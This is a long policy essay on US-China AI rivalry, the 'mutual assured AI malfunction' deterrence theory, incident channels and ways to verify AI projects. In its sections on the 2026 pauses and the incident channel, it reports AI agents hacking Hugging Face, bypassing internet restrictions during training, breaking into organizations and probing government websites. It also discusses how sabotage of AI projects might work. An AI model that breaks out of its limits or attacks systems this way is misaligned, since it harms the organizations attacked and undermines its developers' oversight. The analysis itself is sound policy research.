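Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, was calmer about the report. It noted that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government and wrote that technological competition is no reason to declare war. The Global Times, by contrast, stressed CNAS's closeness to the US government. Nine days later, according to WYSO, it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

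State media also responded to an accusation that China was slowing American data centers by stirring up opposition to them online. OpenAI reported that a group of accounts originating in China had spread messages against data centers on social media, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the issue. Gong and Hu (2026) replied in *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China*, a June 2026 article for the Science Ministry's newspaper, that nobody had offered any evidence. OpenAI builds data centers and has an interest in blaming foreigners for opposition to them. If the Chinese state did run the accounts, it was trying to delay American AI at almost no risk to itself, which is little evidence of whether it would risk a war.

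### Soldiers and scholars

Chinese military doctrine leaves more room for striking first than China's diplomats suggest. The 2001 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the army's Academy of Military Science, distinguishes a political first shot from a military one. If another state violates China's sovereignty, it may already have fired the political shot, and China's attack would then count as a response. This reasoning applies most obviously to Taiwan. An officer could stretch it to cover an American bid for dominance through AI, although building a powerful AI system at home is very different from violating another country's sovereignty.

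Chinese officers also write a great deal about war as a contest between systems, in which an army wins by destroying the nodes that hold the enemy's system together, such as command centers and communications networks. In a war, a data center that helped American forces choose their targets would fit that description, as Amazon's did in Iran's view. These writings concern how to fight a war that has already begun, so they are weak evidence about sabotage to prevent superintelligence. When Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI in 2024, he found experts worried that technical problems could keep their own army from using AI well.

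Chinese officers may also have written about MAIM itself, or about preventive attacks on American data centers, but foreigners would probably miss such a text. The officers' internal studies aren't public, and in 2023 China began to restrict foreign access to parts of its main academic database. The military's public news site, China Military Online, repeated Xi's line that AI must stay under human control.

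MAIM had reached scholars in Beijing by June 2026, when CISS (2026), a center for security studies at Tsinghua University, summarized a RAND paper by Philip Root, a former director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Root models the race to AGI as a game in several stages. Both countries would gain most by cooperating, but according to the digest, "mutual assured AI malfunction" dominates the equilibrium, in which neither country can gain by changing its choices alone. Each has an incentive to hold back the other's AI by damaging its software and hardware. Root thinks they might escape this equilibrium only if both come to believe that misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology would destroy them both.

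In this digest, the term refers more to the motive for sabotage than to the fear of it. A Chinese official who read only the digest might conclude that the Americans were likely to attack. The digest neither endorses nor disputes the theory. It appears in a survey of foreign research, so someone at Tsinghua thought the idea was worth knowing about.

Scholars who wrote under their own names mostly treated American AI as a source of rivalry and shared danger. Three weeks after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Zhao Minghao (2025) of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in *Silicon soldiers of fortune* that American security agencies and technology companies were drawing closer together. One link he mentioned was a national commission on AI. Eric Schmidt had chaired it, so a reader in Beijing had some reason to see MAIM as more than a private theory. Zhao's colleague Cai argued in *Shared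 safety responsibility* that China and the United States must build guardrails together.

Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute criticized the comparison of AGI to nuclear weapons when Kankan News asked him about the CNAS report. He said that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, will be a foundation for nearly all future technology, and that nobody would call the internet a weapon. This is a fair objection to bombing data centers as if they were missile silos, but a monopoly on AGI is no less frightening, because the technology built on it would include new weapons.

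Some Chinese scientists take the extreme risks of AI seriously. Yi Zeng, the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". He was worried about humanity as a whole and wanted countries to cooperate.

| Who | Statement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Li Qiang, June 2026 | Warned of "losing control of technology" | None; he named no rival |
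| Leader: Xi Jinping, July 2026 | AI should not be a single country's "solo performance" | Competition |
| Regulator: Cyberspace Administration, July 2025 | Nvidia's chips may have backdoors | Threat |
| Ministry: Commerce, September 2026 | Washington seeks to monopolize computing power | Competition |
| Ministry: Foreign Affairs, September 2026 | Objected to "vicious competition" | Competition |
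| Ministry: State Security, September 2026 | American models endanger critical infrastructure | Threat |
| State media: Global Times, September 2026 | Containment of China has slipped into "fantasies of force" | Threat |
| Scholar: Zhao Minghao, March 2025 | US security agencies and AI companies are drawing together | Competition |

The grades for the Commerce Ministry and Xi could be half a step higher, because both accused the United States of holding China back. But nobody in the table treats American success as something China would not tolerate.

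### Mainly economics, or secret plans?

Chinese leaders may use such restrained language because they see AI mainly as a matter of economic growth and international rules. Or they may fear an American monopoly and have plans to prevent it, but keep both the fear and the plans secret.

The economic explanation fits much of what Beijing did. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through industry, consumer goods, health care and government. The policy set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. By June 2026 China had more than 500 million users of AI products, according to Chen's essay. The government also let its leading developers give away their models' weights, even to American rivals.

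Beijing's chip policy is even harder to reconcile with fear of an American superintelligence within a few years. A government with that fear would want every good chip it could get. But Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and were slow to allow imports of the H200, apparently to give Chinese chipmakers a market. They were accepting slower progress in the short term to become independent later. Fear of backdoors may have contributed, but it can't have been overwhelming, because Chinese developers kept training models on Nvidia chips abroad.

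There is strong precedent for China concealing threats from the public, though. It publicly denied the intrusions into American utilities, while its officials in Geneva reportedly used them as a veiled threat. Chinese officials also have good reasons not to discuss any plans against American AI openly. Doing so would justify tighter American security and more chip controls, and frighten the countries that China was inviting into its new organization.

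Even so, American officials eventually told reporters about the Geneva meeting, and no similar account of a private Chinese warning about superintelligence has become public. The economic explanation therefore seems more likely to be right about China's leaders up to mid-2026. The army or the Ministry of State Security could still have contingency plans, since both prepare for many things that their leaders never order.

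A leak could show whether Beijing was trying to catch up with the US AI program or preparing to sabotage it. In February 2024, someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the police and intelligence agencies, and the files showed what its customers had asked for. If similar files contained orders for training methods and chip designs, that would suggest an effort to catch up, while orders for the layout of a cooling system in Abilene, the number of spare transformers or the location of a developer's backup copies would suggest sabotage.

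The location of hidden access would help for the same reason. Intruders who kept hidden access to a substation that serves only an AI campus could hardly be preparing to cause a wider blackout during a war over Taiwan. Changes in policy would be easier to observe. If Beijing suddenly stopped its developers from releasing model weights, put the country's best chips under military control and bought every foreign chip it could, that would be evidence that it feared losing everything by coming second, but not that it had decided to attack.

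## Did the two governments agree on red lines, warnings or inspections?

Neither Washington nor Beijing publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge, so the lack of public threats is a problem for the theory. From 2024 to early December 2026, the two governments announced no red line for AI development, described no escalation ladder and accepted no inspections of AI projects. They did agree to warn each other about AI accidents and to keep talking.

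### Common knowledge

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a homeowner keeps a fierce dog. A burglar who doesn't know about the dog isn't deterred, so he breaks in and gets bitten. A burglar who has heard barking stays away, but the owner doesn't know that he heard it, and may mistake the next stranger at the gate for a thief who isn't afraid of dogs. A sign on the gate solves both problems, because the burglar knows about the dog and the owner knows that he knows. The owner can then conclude that anyone who climbs over the gate has decided to risk being bitten.

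Without a stated red line, an American company might automate its research without knowing that the Chinese government considered this intolerable, and the Chinese government might mistake the company's work for deliberate defiance. Governments could also misread sabotage. If hackers shut down the cooling at a data center in Texas, the US president would have to decide whether China was stopping one AI project or starting a war over Taiwan.

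A government can make such a threat privately, because only the rival's leaders need to hear it. China's hints in Geneva about Volt Typhoon took about four months to reach the press, so a private warning about AI in the autumn of 2026 could still be secret. But Jacob Stokes's advice in August 2026 suggests that American agencies had not yet worked out when they would intervene against a Chinese project. If so, they could hardly have told Beijing where the red line was.

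### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known agreement between the United States and China on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States had already adopted the rule on human control for its own forces in 2022, so the agreement did not require the Pentagon to change its plans.

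It was a political statement, and neither president offered the other a way to check it. In November 2026, Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

The statement covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It doesn't limit chips, training runs or what AI systems can do, so a government could comply fully and still build superintelligence. It also doesn't address the threat to nuclear deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which comes from AI that can track submarines or help shoot down missiles. A president could keep control of the decision to launch and still lose much of his arsenal if an enemy found his submarines.

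### The incident channel and the dialogue

US and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They published separate accounts of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports what the presidents said around the summit.

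| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The president's own words | Trump wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" | Xi wanted AI development "always under human control" |

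The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. He disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had started using the new one instead. The name is therefore no evidence that the two presidents discussed a strategic monopoly. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept the old one in the text it published a day later.

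Trump also claimed that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". If so, the two presidents agreed not to restrict AI development.

The channel is for dangers that the two countries share. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave as examples AI agents behaving in unexpected ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave similar examples. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow if an autonomous agent got into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentioned an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

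A warning of this kind could prevent a serious misunderstanding. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might have spent that week suspecting the NSA. Washington could have corrected the mistake with a call, but only after OpenAI had worked out what had happened and told the government. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

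The two governments had not agreed on any of these by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defense ministers.

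The United States and the Soviet Union reached a more specific agreement in 1971. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond its own territory toward the other. An equivalent agreement for AI would require notice before an unusually large training run or before a company lets AI systems take over its research. Neither the United States nor China promised anything like that in September 2026.

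### The exchange due in November

On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, and he planned to advance the dialogue at the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, China.

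The presidents met there on November 19 and discussed AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

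The two governments exchanged views on AI in November, as they had promised, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The known result is an understanding about military operations, and the evidence for it is mainly what Bessent told a television interviewer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Like the statement in Lima, it restricts how armed forces use AI but does not restrict AI development.

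Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. The November results fit his view fairly well. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

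### A false report about a Chinese ship

A mistake from earlier in 2026 gives some idea of how the United States handled a misreading of China before the channel existed. CNN revealed it on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

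Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, though not the ship. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

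CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about what would have followed a boarding that never took place. In November 2025 American forces had reportedly boarded another ship, which was taking military-related cargo from China to Iran, and no war followed.

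The Americans caught the error themselves, very late. Neither Ynet nor Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* mentions any contact with Beijing. Experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce. The incident also shows that the understanding in Shenzhen might require very little. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people supervised the AI throughout. People questioned the chatbot, sent out the report and planned the boarding, so the operation would have met Bessent's condition.

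The case has no direct bearing on AI projects. It doesn't show how often analysts make such mistakes, or whether they would misjudge a data center as they did a cargo.

In 1993, an inspection settled a dispute between the United States and China over what a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying. The United States insisted that it was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China let a Saudi team with American advisers search the ship in a Saudi port. They found no such ingredients, but the American government did not apologize.

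### How ready are the inspection methods?

AI projects are harder to inspect than a ship's cargo because running chips look much the same whatever they are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed several ways to check these projects, including location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called work on such methods "early yet promising".

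Location checks are the closest to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away and can't be in China. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key and using it on another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install and which would be available first on its Blackwell chips.

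This would help find smuggled chips. But it would not help with Huawei's chips unless Huawei built something similar, and it would not reveal what a chip is computing. China is also unlikely to welcome it, since its regulators already suspected backdoors in Nvidia's chips.

To find out what the chips are doing, an inspector can rerun part of the work. The developer keeps a record of a training run, including the data and regular copies of the model. The inspector picks stretches of the run at random, repeats them on trusted computers and compares the results. The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the run. If 5 percent of a long record is false, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false part.

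Similar checks exist for inference, the main work of an intelligence recursion. In November 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues published a method that compares a model's output with a trusted rerun. In their tests, a few hundred words of output were enough to detect that a compressed version had replaced the model.

Checks like these can confirm that the declared work took place but can't rule out undeclared work on other chips, so inspectors also have to account for every chip on the site and for chips elsewhere. They might also need to read what the models have been asked to do, which would expose the developer's secrets. Arnold's objection that the same access can be used for both monitoring and theft applies to inspectors as much as to spies.

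AI-assisted inspection is meant to get around this. The two governments would agree on an AI model and install it on a sealed computer in the data center. The model would read the code and logs, answer a few agreed questions, such as whether AI systems were designing their successors without human researchers, and pass on nothing else. However, the host could give the model false records, and each government would worry that the other had hidden a fault in it during training. No two hostile governments are known to have used such an inspector, and the method is much less developed than the location checks.

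In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed how governments might verify an agreement on large-scale AI. They described six approaches, based on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, such as whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance by combining these approaches, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. An agreement signed in late 2026 would therefore have had to rely mostly on visits, interviews and records until better tools were ready.

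Inspectors also need a rule to check companies against. A recursion without any human researchers is easy to define, but no company will get there in one step. If AI does 90 percent of a company's research and people approve the rest without reading it closely, the two governments could disagree about whether the company has crossed the line. Comparing their methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, would be a modest start toward shared definitions.

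### Can a vague threat deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. They note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws influence what people do even though they often rely on vague words such as "reasonable". They accept that some red lines, such as a ban on "AGI", are too vague. They think governments should start with a rough line and clarify it in continuing talks.

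This is a good answer to critics who want an exact threshold. It is also compatible with common knowledge, since two governments can both know that a line exists without knowing precisely where it is. But a rival that has heard nothing has no reason to suspect a line. Although American officials have told rivals that a catastrophic cyberattack could bring a military response, as of 2026 they had not told China that any kind of AI development could.

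Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if talks fail, a state can use early sabotage to warn its rival that the rival has gone too far. That works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage and guesses the reason for it, so covert sabotage would be a poor warning.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction argue that deterrence leads naturally to cooperation. Governments won't readily let inspectors in without a strong reason, they say, but fear of sabotage could provide one. A government that wants to avoid an attack has a reason to prove that its project is harmless, and a rival that could disrupt the project would be able to enforce an agreement. There is some precedent for fear leading to agreements, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

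The first steps between the United States and China had a different cause. Bessent said the channel was a response to the danger from stray AI agents and criminal hackers, and it followed a summer in which American AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Diplomats may prefer to mention such dangers even when they are worried about something worse, but nothing on record connects the talks with a fear of sabotage. These shared dangers produced only a channel and some conversations, so Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that governments would need a stronger motive before they accepted inspectors.

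### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China do the opposite of MAIM and formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Under his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would also collect as much intelligence as it can on foreign AI, keep up with the leaders in AI, and prepare its infrastructure and people to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He considers this resilience the most important part.

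His plan follows from his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment will give one country the chance to dominate. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate disasters, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control, and that bombing a rival's data centers would prevent few of them. He also argues that MAIM misapplies the lesson of the Cold War. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to disarm the other with a first strike, but MAIM would require both to remain vulnerable to such a strike.

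He and colleagues at RAND had earlier argued that MAIM's threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection applies more to stopping a country's whole AI industry than to delaying a single project, which might depend on one campus. They also warned that each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the false report about the ship's cargo makes that more plausible.

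Mazarr wrote that neither government seemed to expect a moment of profound strategic defeat, and their public language up to late 2026 fits that description. His forecast is harder to judge. If a recursion did give one country a sudden lead, the country that had fallen behind might abandon its promise when the promise mattered most.

The two governments made a similar promise in September 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A pledge not to sabotage AI would be even harder to check, because it is rarely obvious who or what caused a training run to fail.

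Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further than Mazarr and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development itself is the rational choice for each country. Philip Root's model of the same race produced a result closer to sabotage. Such results depend heavily on how much the modeler assumes each government would gain from winning, which neither government has revealed.

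Mazarr suggests that the United States could hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure to make a first strike pointless. But he also wants the United States to reassure China, partly through transparency, and hiding sites would undermine that.

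## No sabotage of a rival's frontier project is publicly known: does that show deterrence?

The US and Chinese governments never promised to leave each other's AI projects alone, yet as of early December 2026 nobody had publicly shown that either had sabotaged one of the other's. Successful deterrence would produce this public record, but so would several other situations.

### The record in December 2026

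The nearest thing to an exception is Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers during the war. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the buildings housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. Ukraine later hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

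A state at war will evidently attack buildings that hold AI supercomputers. But Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities, and Yandex was not close to the frontier. The reported disruption was to email, payments and navigation.

Hackers also got into a system that the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies use to analyze publicly available information. Ynet's *חשד למתקפת סייבר סינית על ה-CIA* relays a New York Times report in which two people familiar with the case said that early signs pointed to China. One sign was that the hackers used a security tool that a Chinese engineer had published in July. Anyone could have downloaded the tool, so this is weak evidence, and investigators did not yet know who was responsible. The hackers reached only unclassified information, and none of the reported victims was an AI developer.

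In the comments below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the 2025 paper suggested that stealing a model's weights is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that view, the distillation that Washington accuses Chinese companies of might also count, and there would be no absence of known sabotage to explain. But MAIM depends on a threat to stop a rival's project, and copying a model leaves the project running.

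### How close did anyone come to the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat an intelligence recursion as clear grounds for disruption. If no company had reached one by late 2026, neither government had needed to decide whether to act.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which announced on September 17, 2026, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure is based on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level that Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above.

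None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement. The 26 percent is a poor guide to how far Anthropic had got toward a recursion, because Claude could lead all of the company's research while people still chose every task.

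A count of AI agents would be no better. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks once described the red line as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A spy who knew only that number might have concluded that the company was well past the line. The company's Slack messages would be more useful to a spy, because Anthropic compiled its figures from those and other internal records.

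In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether that would count as a recursion depends on how much the system does without supervision.

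All this rests largely on what companies choose to publish about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risk from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included a staff survey's small sample and coarse questions. Even less evidence is available about Chinese developers. Probably nobody had crossed the line by December 2026, but an outsider can't be sure.

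### When would AI research start to feed itself?

Hendrycks and colleagues are alarmed by a recursion because they expect it to speed up AI progress dramatically. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when such a speed-up would happen. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as a speed-up in AI progress that AI systems can produce without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips.

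Their model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Each link has a strength, called an elasticity, which measures how much one quantity responds in proportion to another. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths multiply to more than one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

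Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for models, and estimate its response to better algorithms at about 6.5. The condition is then 1 × 6.5 × the response of research effort > 1, so that response must exceed about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by that much.

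The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

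Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they call their calculation rough. They also see evidence that the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

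Their model also shows that a company can cross the red line without creating the danger it is meant to prevent. A company could automate its research completely and its progress could still slow, because experiments have to wait for chips or new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic had already met a bottleneck of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was generating so much code, human reviewers became the constraint. If AI did 80 percent of a job instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 20 percent, the job would go only five times as fast.

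The opposite case is more worrying for a government that relies on the red line. The condition does not require full automation, so AI progress could start to speed up further progress while people still supervised every project. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February report, which it thought had overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. A rival that waited for full automation might act too late.

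Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems could become very good at optimizing AI software without improving nearly as much at other economically valuable work. If they lagged in weapons research too, recursive AI improvement would not produce a strategic monopoly, and a rival that sabotaged the project would have risked a war for little gain.

### Why did developers pause in 2026?

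Several American developers held back in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the pause had lasted two weeks and covered training for models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

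In September OpenAI paused again, stopping work in which its most capable models used tools. It reported that the trigger was an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during a training run. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, announced on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

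The companies said they paused because of their own models' behavior, and nothing public connects the pauses with fear of a foreign attack. This doesn't quite rule out deterrence. Delaney points out that the United States could give in to threats of sabotage while claiming to slow down over its own safety concerns.

In this case, though, there is good evidence for the stated reason. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realized that its own agents had probably carried it out, and METR studied what the agents had done. OpenAI also made ending its September pause conditional on better safeguards against its own models. If it had paused because it feared Chinese hackers, it would have had to wait for the Chinese government to change its behavior, or for better defenses against outsiders.

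The American government wasn't the one holding back, either. In September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports. MAIM is a theory about states, but companies made these decisions while their government was urging them on.

In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, his 2025 summary introducing the paper, Hendrycks described governments racing for military advantage and wrote that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". Anthropic partly agreed. According to The Next Web, it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and it proposed a system that would let developers in several countries slow down together and check on one another. Such a system would need much the same verification as the one Hendrycks and colleagues want, but Anthropic saw its value without a threat of sabotage.

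### Four explanations for the silence

There are four plausible reasons why no sabotage is publicly known, defined here so that they don't overlap. "Deterrence" means someone could have crossed the line but chose not to for fear of sabotage. "No crossing" means governments would have sabotaged a recursion, but nobody was able to start one. "Unwillingness" means governments would not have sabotaged even a recursion. "Secrecy" means sabotage happened but stayed hidden.

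| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What had become public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Companies stop short of automated research, or officials rule it out because of the risk of attack | Companies announce targets for automated research and report rapid progress toward them |
| No crossing | Hackers prepare access to AI campuses, and warnings grow sharper as automation advances | Hackers had access to American utilities, but no agency has linked it to a frontier data center; no government has issued such a warning |
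| Unwillingness | Governments keep to trade controls, copying and competition, however far automation goes | They did so, but without a recursion to test their patience |
| Secrecy | Training runs fail for no clear reason, companies suddenly dismiss staff or rebuild their systems, and details leak later | No known case that points to a foreign government |

The table may make the evidence for unwillingness look stronger than it is, because until a recursion begins, a government that intends to act only against a recursion behaves just like one that is unwilling to act at all.

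Secret sabotage is hard to rule out because it can slow a project without stopping it. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players commonly had the United States and China sabotage each other covertly. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which it halted development. The players knew that the game was about superintelligence, so they may have been much more willing to attack than officials would be. Still, rapid progress doesn't prove that nobody interfered, because it might have been faster without interference.

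### What is the silence worth as evidence?

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of each explanation. One multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Secrecy is considered later, because a lack of public reports can't directly show whether hidden sabotage took place.

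Suppose three explanations start out equally likely: deterrence worked, nobody crossed the line, or governments were unwilling to sabotage a rival. If deterrence worked, the chance of no known sabotage might be 0.95, because an attack could still happen by mistake. If nobody crossed the line, it might also be 0.95, because a nervous government could strike too early. If governments were unwilling, it would be 1. Since the explanations started out equally likely, the new probability of deterrence is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 + 1), or about 0.33, slightly below where it started.

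Nothing has really changed. All three explanations made silence very likely, so the silence can't help to choose between them.

The companies' behavior is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic openly pursued automated AI research, which fear of sabotage should have discouraged most. Suppose the chance that they would do so was 0.2 if deterrence was working, 0.6 if no project had yet gone far enough to provoke an attack, and 0.8 if governments were unwilling to attack.

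| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of no known sabotage | Probability after the silence | Chance of open pursuit | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| No crossing | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Unwillingness | 0.33 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

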